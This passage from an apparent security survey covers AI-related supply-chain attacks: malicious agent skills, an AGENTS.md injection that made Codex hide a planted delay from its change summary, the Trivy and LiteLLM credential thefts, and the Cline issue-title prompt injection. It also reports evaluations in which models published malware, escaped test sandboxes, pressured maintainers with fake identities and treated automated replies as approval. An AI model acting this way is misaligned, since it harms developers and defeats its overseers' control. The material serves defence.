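| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 384 |

In the detailed results of *MalSkillBench*, Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills and did nearly as well on text as on code, while the other scanners did much worse on text. These results contradict the abstract, where 98.4% is the best scanner's detection rate for code attacks alone and its rate for text attacks is far lower.

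Detection rates were lower for text attacks because code attacks leave concrete evidence, such as a connection to an unknown server, while a text attack may consist only of sentences that set a role, a goal or a style of reply. Harmless skills contain similar sentences, so scanners have to check whether they serve the skill's advertised purpose. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's language-model scanner each caught only about a third of the skills that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers.

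Sentry's scanner caught more text attacks, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills. If 1% of a registry's skills were malicious, only about one in 25 of the scanner's alarms would be correct. Zhao and colleagues designed a scanner to rely less on a language model's judgement. It translates a skill's instructions into program-like steps, connects them to the bundled scripts and traces where data goes. In a balanced test of 234 skills, it caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones but wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones.

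Ordinary antivirus tools are more useful than their results on generated attacks suggest. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, caught only 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones, and it flagged only four harmless skills. A company that wants to block the attacks circulating now would benefit from a scanner with so few false alarms, although Guo and colleagues warn that testing only on real skills is misleading. The 87.9% figure probably overstates VirusTotal's ability, since many of the real skills had already appeared in public reports. Its detection rate for credential theft was only 9.1%.

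### An instruction file planted by a dependency

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md give an attacker a similar way to direct a coding agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, published in April 2026, describes a demonstration against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NVIDIA's researchers wrote a small program that prints "Hello, World!" using a malicious library they had also written. The attack went as follows:

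1. A developer asks Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".
2. Codex works in an isolated environment without internet access, where the build runs the library's code.
3. The library looks for an environment variable that identifies Codex. If it finds one, it writes a new AGENTS.md file.
4. Codex reads the file, which claims authority over the user's request, and adds a five-minute delay to the start of the program.
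5. As the file instructs, Codex omits the delay from its description of the change and adds a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it. The summary of the pull request (a proposed change that awaits review) leaves it out.

The attack was only partly concealed. The file contained instructions for Codex to ignore the user's request, and the altered program that NVIDIA shows still prints "Hello, World!". A developer who read the change or ran the program would have noticed that something was wrong.

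NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. In August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond what attackers could already do with a compromised dependency and existing model services. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but argues that agents add to the risk in a new way.

OpenAI is right about the delay itself. The malicious library could have caused it without Codex by pausing for five minutes whenever the program called it. It could also have edited the program's source code directly, since it could write files in the project.

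The argument is weaker when the agent can do things that the library cannot, because a planted instruction file would then give the attacker new powers. With internet access off, the library could not call an outside model to write code suited to each project, but it could use Codex for that. Codex could also write a misleading description of the change, which would reach a human reviewer outside the isolated environment. In other settings, an agent might have access to email or company databases through tools that the library's code could not use.

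The reply also applies only to attackers who can already run code. An attacker who gets a change accepted into a project can alter its AGENTS.md without a malicious dependency, although NVIDIA did not test that route. Worms have also written to assistants' configuration files.

NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies, which would stop a later malicious update from planting the AGENTS.md file. It also suggests restricting who can change instruction files and watching for unexpected edits. In the demonstration, the new AGENTS.md was not in the project's recorded history, so an agent that followed only instruction files in that history would have ignored it.

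### How much is new about skills and instruction files

Most known skill attacks use old techniques. Fake prerequisites trick people as well as agents, and the Paperclip clones combined a lookalike publisher with a malicious update. Existing precautions would have helped. A user who pinned the clean version of a Paperclip skill would have kept that version after 11 July, and checking the publisher's name could have exposed the clone from the start.

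Attacks in text, or split between text and code, more plausibly have a new cause than attacks in code alone, because a model interprets the text and then acts on it with the user's permissions. Still, a person who installs a malicious skill has chosen to follow a stranger's instructions, much like someone who runs a stranger's program. The old remedy is to limit what the program can access. As with tool poisoning, sandboxing the skill's scripts is not enough, but an agent could also limit its other tools while it uses the skill. For example, an agent with no network access could not upload the PowerPoint file.

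Such limits don't settle ambiguous cases, where a skill needs the same access for legitimate work as for an attack. Schmotz and colleagues recommend giving each skill only the privileges it needs and checking whether the company has authorised each action with outside effects. Both ideas are familiar from ordinary access control, but they are harder to apply to free text because someone has to decide in advance which destinations and actions are acceptable for each task.

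The problem occurs in multiple registries and in agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The evidence of real attacks is stronger than for tool poisoning, since researchers have confirmed malicious skills that try to take control of an agent. But the two main collections contain only a few dozen of these, compared with hundreds that install ordinary malware.

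## Stolen publishing credentials and packages that spread themselves

Most malicious skills deliver ordinary password-stealing malware. If the victim maintains software that others use, the malware may find a publishing credential. The attacker can then publish a malicious release through the genuine project, with no need for a lookalike name or a persuasive description, and everyone who installs the latest version gets it. Attackers did this to several widely used AI packages in 2026 without having to fool a model.

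### From a security scanner to a model gateway

Trivy, an open source program from Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, often through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service.

Aqua Security (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own GitHub Actions set-up and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code at about 17:43 UTC, according to the timeline in TechNadu (2026).

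A tag is a label that points to one commit, and anyone with enough access can move it. A project that referred to trivy-action by a redirected tag ran the attackers' code at its next build, even though its own files had not changed. A project that referred to the original commit by its hash would have kept the old code. Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* (2026) explains that the malicious release could steal the secrets that GitHub stores for a project's pipeline. According to a timeline by Robert, a blogger, the attack was contained about three hours after it began, but the containment failed, and more malicious copies of Trivy appeared on Docker Hub, a registry for packaged applications, on 22 March.

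One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to many model providers. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, give the company's own post-mortem. They blame three weaknesses in its pipeline:

- Every step ran in one shared environment, so the security scan could read secrets meant for the release step.
- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and other registries were permanent and stored in environment variables.
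- The scan did not pin Trivy to a fixed version.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a different build service, so the compromise probably came through the malicious Trivy program itself rather than the redirected GitHub tags.

With the stolen PyPI token, the attackers could skip the pipeline and upload directly. Version 1.82.7 appeared on 24 March at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The first ran its malicious code when a program imported the altered file. The second added a startup file that ran the code whenever Python started. LiteLLM's source code on GitHub was not altered, so reviewing it would not have revealed the malicious code.

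LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes malicious releases of another package, telnyx, to the same exposure through Trivy.

### Why attackers want a gateway

A company can run LiteLLM as a proxy, a server that handles all its requests to models. The proxy needs a key for each provider, can keep those keys in a database, and receives every prompt and reply. The March malware targeted credentials, but someone who controls the proxy could also read confidential documents sent to a model, or alter a reply to a coding agent so that the agent runs a different command.

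An unrelated bug, which LiteLLM (2026) dates to 18 March, could copy users' API keys into the gateway's logs in readable form during checks on requests.

Researchers at the security company Endor Labs linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that they saw a deliberate pattern in the group's targets, which included the security scanners Trivy and KICS, and then LiteLLM. All three run in places that are likely to hold valuable credentials.

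LiteLLM also reached people who had never chosen it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers install it as a dependency. FutureSearch (2026), whose staff discovered the malware, examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions. The figure does not show how many packages actually installed them. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies, and its users were not affected.

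### Packages that republish themselves

In the LiteLLM attack, people apparently chose the next target. A worm automates that choice. Suppose a developer who maintains four npm packages installs an infected one:

1. The malicious code runs and searches the developer's machine for an npm publishing token.
2. It uses the token to find out which packages the developer can publish.
3. It adds a copy of itself to each of the four, raises the version numbers and publishes them.
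4. Other maintainers install the new versions, and the code starts again on their machines.

Most people who install a package don't maintain one, so most infections go no further. The worm grows only if each infected maintainer infects, on average, more than one other maintainer before the registry removes the packages. If that average is three, one infected maintainer leads to 81 newly infected maintainers in the fourth round, but if it is one half, the outbreak soon dies out. A worm spreads best through packages that other maintainers use, and every credential that expires or requires a second approval lowers the average.

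Phoenix Security reports that npm tokens from the Trivy theft started such a worm, CanisterWorm, which infected at least 47 packages. The best-known line of npm worms is named after Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido discovered an attack named Mini Shai-Hulud, which produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the two PyPI packages was mistralai, Mistral AI's official Python library, in version 2.4.6.

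That malware ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it sends requests directly to Mistral's servers instead of using mistralai. Writing that code takes more work than installing a library, but it means having one fewer publisher to trust.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM's developers replaced the permanent PyPI token with Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved pipeline a short-lived token for each release. They also signed their container images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in the office. But on 21 October, their pipeline built and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

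The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's root-cause analysis:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform went into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the organisation's owner and gave full access to every repository.
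3. The attacker used this access to run pipeline jobs that stole the tokens of two maintainers.
4. The attacker triggered the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step worked because the team had relaxed the laptop rule that week. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the team wanted two engineers to be able to send customers bug fixes every day. The attacker also made the pipeline pull its source from Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. LiteLLM first traced the tokens to another deployment's logs, but later said its early updates were partly inaccurate and published the root-cause analysis two days after the attack.

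The March reforms had removed the credential that the first attacker stole, but they did not protect against someone who could operate the pipeline, because PyPI would issue a fresh token for that person's release. A GitHub token that could change the pipeline had in effect become a publishing credential.

### A build system that can request credentials

The malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework on 17 November exploited the same kind of access from inside the victim's machine. Besides stealing stored secrets, the malware could search the environments of up to 300 other running processes and request new tokens. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* lists the Azure services the malware tried to reach, including storage, a secrets vault and AI services.

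These requests are possible because cloud companies encourage customers to use temporary access tokens in pipelines instead of storing permanent passwords. The build service gives a running job a signed statement of its identity, which the job exchanges for a token. A cloud server can get a token in a similar way. The provider checks which job or server sent the request, but cannot tell whether it came from the developer's code or from a malicious package running beside it.

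Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that such a build system "is itself a credential". Replacing every stored password is therefore not enough. The security company StepSecurity adds that replacing them does not cancel identity tokens that a provider has already issued, so victims also have to review what their build jobs and servers may request. Temporary tokens are still an improvement because they limit how long stolen access lasts, but they do not limit what malicious code can do while a job is running.

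Within minutes, the attacker made a second version that restored Microsoft's original startup code for the package and moved the malicious hook to a separate file, which made the change harder to spot. It also added requests for GitHub Actions identity tokens.

Lock files record the exact version of every dependency. A lock file that already specified 1.26.0 and its hash would have kept that version, but one created or updated during the attack would not have helped. IT-Administrator claims that lock files would not have protected users because the releases came from the real publisher, which seems wrong for existing projects.

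Microsoft closed the framework's source repository as a precaution and at the end of November could not say when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. Attackers had already used Durable Task, another Microsoft Python package, to spread malware in May.

### Downloads are not victims

Reports of these attacks usually lead with a number of downloads, but the numbers measure different things:

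| Malicious release | Time on PyPI | Downloads | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 | PyPI's own count |
| LiteLLM, March | 46 minutes | 46,996 | FutureSearch's count from PyPI data |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 41 minutes | About 49,000 | Count by the security company Wiz |
| agent-framework, November | 31 minutes, then about 8 | About 150 | Estimate from average downloads |

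The two March counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. The download rates are similar, at about 780 and 1,020 a minute. The lower count covers both malicious versions (Willison, 2026), so a missing version does not explain the gap. LiteLLM's post-mortem gives an even shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. But both shorter periods would have ended before PyPI received its first malware report, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, so its figure is the most credible.

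PyPI also used its count to estimate how many installations took the newest version. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 downloads a minute, so 780 malicious downloads a minute suggests that 40% to 50% of installations did. The same calculation for October gives about 21%, using the security company Socket's figure of 23 million downloads a week. The share may have fallen because more users pinned LiteLLM or delayed their updates after the first attack. But the October numbers come from different companies, so the fall could partly reflect differences in how they count downloads.

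None of these totals gives the number of victims. A pipeline that installs LiteLLM fifty times a day adds fifty downloads for one company, and mirrors and security scanners download packages without using them. The totals can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and distribute it internally to hundreds of machines.

Stolen data is better evidence of harm. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. That is about one domain for every 48 downloads in PyPI's count. A link to a domain does not prove that anyone broke into the company, and the archive may not contain everything the attackers took.

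There is no comparable evidence for agent-framework. Its 192,534 monthly downloads include every version. TechRadar wrote that hundreds of thousands of developers rely on the package daily, which seems to treat monthly downloads as a count of people. TechRadar's own estimate of downloads of the malicious versions is about a thousandth of the monthly total.

### Selling access to someone else's models

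Credentials for AI services are valuable even to a thief who has no interest in the victim's software. Large models are expensive to run, and providers charge the key's owner. Criminals can use the models at the victim's expense or sell the access, for example by forwarding buyers' requests with a stolen key. Security companies call this LLMjacking.

The October malware was well suited to this because it looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the provider keys in LiteLLM's database. About four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials and checking whether they could reach models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them. This is good evidence that the attacker wanted access to models, but not that they sold it. Model access was not the only aim, since Help Net Security reports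 that in a few cases the attacker also explored the victim's other AWS accounts and permissions.

A company may first notice such a theft on its bill. A spending limit on each key would reduce the loss but would not stop the thief from using the same cloud credentials for something else.

### Old causes and new places to hide

These attacks mostly belong to an old class of vulnerability. Their root causes were credentials that stayed valid after they were needed or gave too much access, and tools that ran outside code without checking whether it had changed. Existing remedies would have worked at several points. Aqua could have replaced all of Trivy's credentials after the first break-in, LiteLLM could have pinned the scanner in March, and revoking one key in May would have closed the route the October attacker used. The problem recurs across unrelated products, but it did so before any of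 them involved AI.

The attacks therefore support the sceptics. LiteLLM and agent-framework are AI software, but an attacker could have done the same to a popular payment library. AI does change what a thief can take, since one gateway may hold keys to many providers and a developer's machine now holds logins for coding agents.

Coding agents also give malware new places to persist. The March LiteLLM malware could install a background service on Linux that kept checking for further programs to run, a standard technique that investigators know to look for. Attackers can use a coding agent's settings for the same purpose, as with the project-init skill. Uninstalling the infected package leaves the altered settings file in place. If the file is in a shared project, a developer can pass it on to colleagues who never installed the package.

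The technique is old, but a company cleaning up after a malicious package can easily miss the file if it checks only Python's startup files and the operating system's services.

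## Coding agents as a way into software releases

LiteLLM's attackers gained publishing access through a compromised scanner and later through a leaked key. A project can also give attackers a way to gain this access if it runs a coding agent in its build pipeline and lets the public send the agent text.

Anyone with a GitHub account can post issues, which are bug reports and requests, to open source projects there. Sorting them is called triage. An older triage program might look for the word "crash" and add a label, and no wording could make it do anything else. An agent reads the whole issue and decides how to use the tools the maintainers have given it. If those tools include a command shell, a stranger who writes a persuasive issue may be able to run commands inside the pipeline. To do that before, outsiders needed an accepted code change, a maintainer's account or a pipeline that ran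 strangers' code by mistake.

### From an issue title to a publishing token

Cline is an open source coding agent that runs in code editors and, as a separate program, on the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a triage job that used Anthropic's Claude. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, describes how an attacker could get from that job to Cline's releases. Cline's own account, by Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, agrees with him on the route:

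1. Any GitHub user could start the triage job by opening an issue. The job copied the issue's title into the model's prompt and gave the model a shell.
2. The title could claim that a tool had failed and that the agent had to install a helper package before continuing. The package's install script would run before the model could inspect it.
3. The triage job could not change Cline's source code, but it shared a build cache with the job that published a test version every night. A build cache stores downloaded dependencies so that later jobs can reuse them. Code running in the triage job could replace the stored dependencies with altered ones.
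4. The nightly job would load the altered dependencies and run them alongside the tokens for publishing to npm and two editor marketplaces.
5. The attacker could copy those tokens and use them to publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

The cache is the least obvious part of the attack. On GitHub, any job on a project's main branch can read and write the shared cache, even if the maintainers never set the job up to use it. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but it can replace one that GitHub has deleted, and GitHub deletes old entries when the cache gets too large. In November 2025, GitHub started deleting them as soon as the cache exceeds its limit, which Khan says made the attack much easier.

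The tokens used for nightly releases could also publish ordinary ones. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and ordinary extensions under the same publisher. On npm, both kinds of release belonged to one package. Cline's ordinary release job required a maintainer's approval, but someone with a stolen token could upload a release without running that job.

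### What Khan showed and what someone later did

Khan tested only the beginning of this chain, in a copy of Cline's repository and with his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt. He didn't alter Cline's real cache or take Cline's tokens, so he based the rest of his account on Cline's published workflow files and his earlier work with the same cache technique.

Someone else may have gone further, because several of Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February 2026 in a way that Khan recognised from Cacheract, his own public tool for altering build caches. He could not tell whether that person had got in through the triage job or was another researcher.

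Khan had reported the problem on 1 January and tried to reach Cline several more times. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one stayed active. npm's management page for the organisation did not list the exposed token. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously to say they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old token.

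On 17 February, eight days after the disclosure, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous version only in an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, the open source personal assistant. It stayed up for about eight hours, and StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The editor extensions, which have far more users, were not affected.

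Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody received malicious code. That is true of this release, but users still got an agent they had not chosen, and the same script could have installed anything.

Neither account proves how the publisher of version 2.3.0 got the token. Rizwan describes the issue-title route as something an attacker could have done, and Khan only presumes that the publisher exploited the same weakness. The token was certainly exposed and the release was certainly unauthorised, but prompt injection is a likely explanation rather than an established one. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a real prompt-injection attack than it first appears.

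### The permission behind each link

Each link in the chain depended on a permission that Cline could have withheld:

| Link | Permission that allowed it | Without that permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's text reaches the agent | Any GitHub user may start the job | Only trusted accounts can start it |
| The text leads to a command | The agent may use a shell | The agent might mislabel an issue, but it can't install a package |
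| The triage job affects the release job | The release job may load the shared cache | The release job downloads its dependencies afresh |
| Nightly tokens work for ordinary releases | The tokens may publish under Cline's main names | A thief can publish only nightly versions |
| The npm token still works on 17 February | The token has no early expiry date | The token expires before anyone uses it |

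Some of these restrictions would interfere with triage and releases more than others. Limiting triage to trusted accounts would defeat its purpose, since most of the issues worth sorting come from outsiders. Removing shell access would have little effect on triage, because an agent can sort issues by reading them and adding labels. Khan recommends removing the tools for writing and editing files too. Rizwan now calls the old arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Building without the cache adds a few minutes to each release.

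A short-lived token would have prevented the release on 17 February, but it would not necessarily have prevented an earlier release from inside the pipeline, like LiteLLM's in October.

Cline has since removed the triage job, stopped using the cache in release jobs and replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived ones. It also now requires staff to test that revoked credentials no longer work, which is the one change that would have stopped the unauthorized release.

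### A model that published malware during a test

An attack like the one on Cline requires someone to write the misleading issue. In 2026, agents also attacked software supply chains without any outsider directing them.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment, built by the evaluation company Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

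Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Anyone could claim the name, as with the package names that language models invent. The model spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number, tried to find money to pay for one, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It then published a malicious package under the unclaimed name.

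The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic checks removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. According to a longer assessment that Anthropic published later, all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages to examine them. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many ordinary developers were at risk. However, one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database.

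Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the model believed the internet was part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The later assessment withdraws that claim, mainly because of four experiments:

- Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly said so for about 1% of its actions.
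- The researchers replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs.
- They added an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet. The model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.
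- They reminded the model to deal only with the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

The last result matters for anyone who relies on written rules to control an agent, because a rule given at the start of a long task may influence the agent much less by the time it reaches a decision that the rule covers. The original prompt contained no such rule, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that one might have prevented the incident.

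These replays are less realistic than a complete run because they begin partway through a transcript that already contains bad behaviour. The test also differed from normal use in that the model's task was to attack something and the safeguards Anthropic adds to released models were off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

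### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. It ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports no known harm and does not settle how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

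The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but didn't cover how they could use the wider internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

On 28 September the institute published results from a simulation of this kind of attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra's methods included posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

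Several conditions affect how to read the 29.2%:

- The institute tested Astra before its release and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.
- Everything took place in a sandbox without internet access, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.
- The model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, which may have encouraged it to look for a less direct route.
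- Astra often asked for permission and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

The automated reply makes some of the attacks look less like disobedience, since a person could have refused. But the institute also tried stricter instructions that limited the scope to the listed local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

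OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740). In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to get round a production safeguard.

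Both results can be right, because Astra may overstep less often across a broad range of tasks but more often when it has a hacking goal and its permitted methods have failed. The institute's percentages count completed attacks, so they measure skill as well as willingness. A weaker model might try the same thing and fail. But the institute also found more unauthorised activity of other kinds from Astra, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

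The Astra models are more skilled attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had authorised the attacks, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would attack a software project unasked.

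### Registries and hubs that everyone shares

Mythos 5 had no information about the security company whose database it entered. It reached the company through PyPI because the company's scanner automatically installed packages that strangers had published there. A shared registry can spread an agent's mistake to organisations unconnected to the agent's task. It can also stop the spread, as PyPI did when it removed the package and cut off new installations everywhere at once.

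A model hub is also a shared point of failure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. According to Anthropic's summary, the models then reached Hugging Face's production systems. That access alone does not mean that any hosted model was altered, but an intruder who could replace files there could offer a malicious model under the genuine publisher's name. Only users who had recorded the original file's hash could detect the change.

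Sophos, a security company, concludes that authorising a model to attack one target does not confine it to that target. An organisation that runs such tests therefore has to enforce that limit with controls outside the model, such as blocking uploads to public registries.

### A trusted component with no attacker behind it

Khan and Rizwan both say that the techniques in the Cline case were already known and that only the combination was new. The combination did not introduce a new root cause. Ordinary restrictions would have blocked every step, but the project left some of them out for the usual reasons of convenience and oversight. The step from an issue title to a command is harder to prevent in general, because prompt injection has no reliable fix. Cline could avoid the problem by removing the agent's access to a shell, but a coding agent that has to install and test software needs one.

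The Mythos 5 package is harder to classify. The usual definitions assume an outsider who exploits a flaw or takes control of something upstream. Here, a component that the operator trusted opened the account, wrote the malware and used the stolen credentials. Nobody had tampered with it or misled it for that purpose. The security company that installed the package faced an ordinary attack, and isolating its scanner better would have protected its credentials. The operator, however, could have checked the component's publisher, pinned its version and scanned it for malware without finding anything wrong.

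The closest precedent is an employee who misuses legitimate access. Organisations limit that risk by restricting what each person can reach and requiring a second person to approve important actions, and both measures suit agents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This supports the sceptics, but the escape that led to Hugging Face shows that isolation must now withstand a component that actively looks for a way out.

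Models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have shown this behaviour, in tests by different organisations. However, the supply-chain cases all come from cybersecurity exercises with safeguards switched off. An agent that published malware unprompted during routine development work would be much stronger evidence of a new class.

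## Signatures, build records and lists of components

Some of the earlier attacks failed against users who compared a component with a record of what it should be. When attackers moved Trivy's version tags, for example, projects that referred to the original commit by its hash kept the old code. Four kinds of record are in common use:

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
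| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody recorded earlier | Whether the earlier file was safe |
| Signature | Whoever controlled a particular identity vouched for these exact files | Whether that person was honest and still in control of the account |
| Build record | Which system built the file, from what and with which settings | Whether the source was safe |
| Bill of materials | What the product contains, according to the list's author | Whether the list is complete and correct |

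The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing one weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The usual framework for build records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that SLSA records list the builder, the build instructions and parameters, and the hashes of dependencies. SLSA reduced its build levels to three in 2023, though *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes four. The first level requires only that a record exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record, and at the third, the service also isolates each build so that the build's own steps can't forge it.

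A build record would have helped more against the first of the two attacks on LiteLLM than against the second. In March the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their versions with a stolen token. An installer that required a build record from LiteLLM's pipeline would have rejected them. In October the pipeline itself built the malicious version, so its record would have been genuine. The record might have exposed the lookalike source repository, but only if it covered code fetched during the build and somebody noticed the extra hyphen.

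### Signing a model and checking it

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for model signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works with ordinary certificates and keys, or with Sigstore, a service that signs software without permanent keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the second method. A developer who wants to release a model goes through these steps:

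1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a single list, the manifest.
3. The developer or the training pipeline proves its identity through a login provider. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
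4. The program signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into a public log.
5. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model.

The insurance company then checks the model before loading it:

1. It tells the checking program which identity and login provider to expect.
2. The program checks the signature, the certificate and the proof that the log contains them.
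3. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares each result with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one manifest is better than a signature for each file. Separate signatures can become inconsistent, and users have to collect and check them all. Because the manifest lists a hash for each file, a user who needs only the Safetensors version can still check that version and ignore the pickle. The short-lived certificate leaves no permanent signing key to steal, and if someone monitors the log, a company can discover signatures that an insider has made in its name.

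A signature check depends on the identity that the user expects. The Open-OSS account could have signed its fake copy of OpenAI's model with a valid signature, and a user who believed that Open-OSS belonged to OpenAI would have seen no warning.

A signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing the weights but not the templates that wrap a user's prompt. An attacker could change a template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would rule out this attack.

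CoSAI recommends checking a model right after download and again just before loading it, but many serving systems do neither. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes KServe, which runs models across many servers. Each new copy of a model server typically downloads the weights as it starts, after the platform's security checks have finished, so an attacker who replaces the stored file can get the replacement running unchecked.

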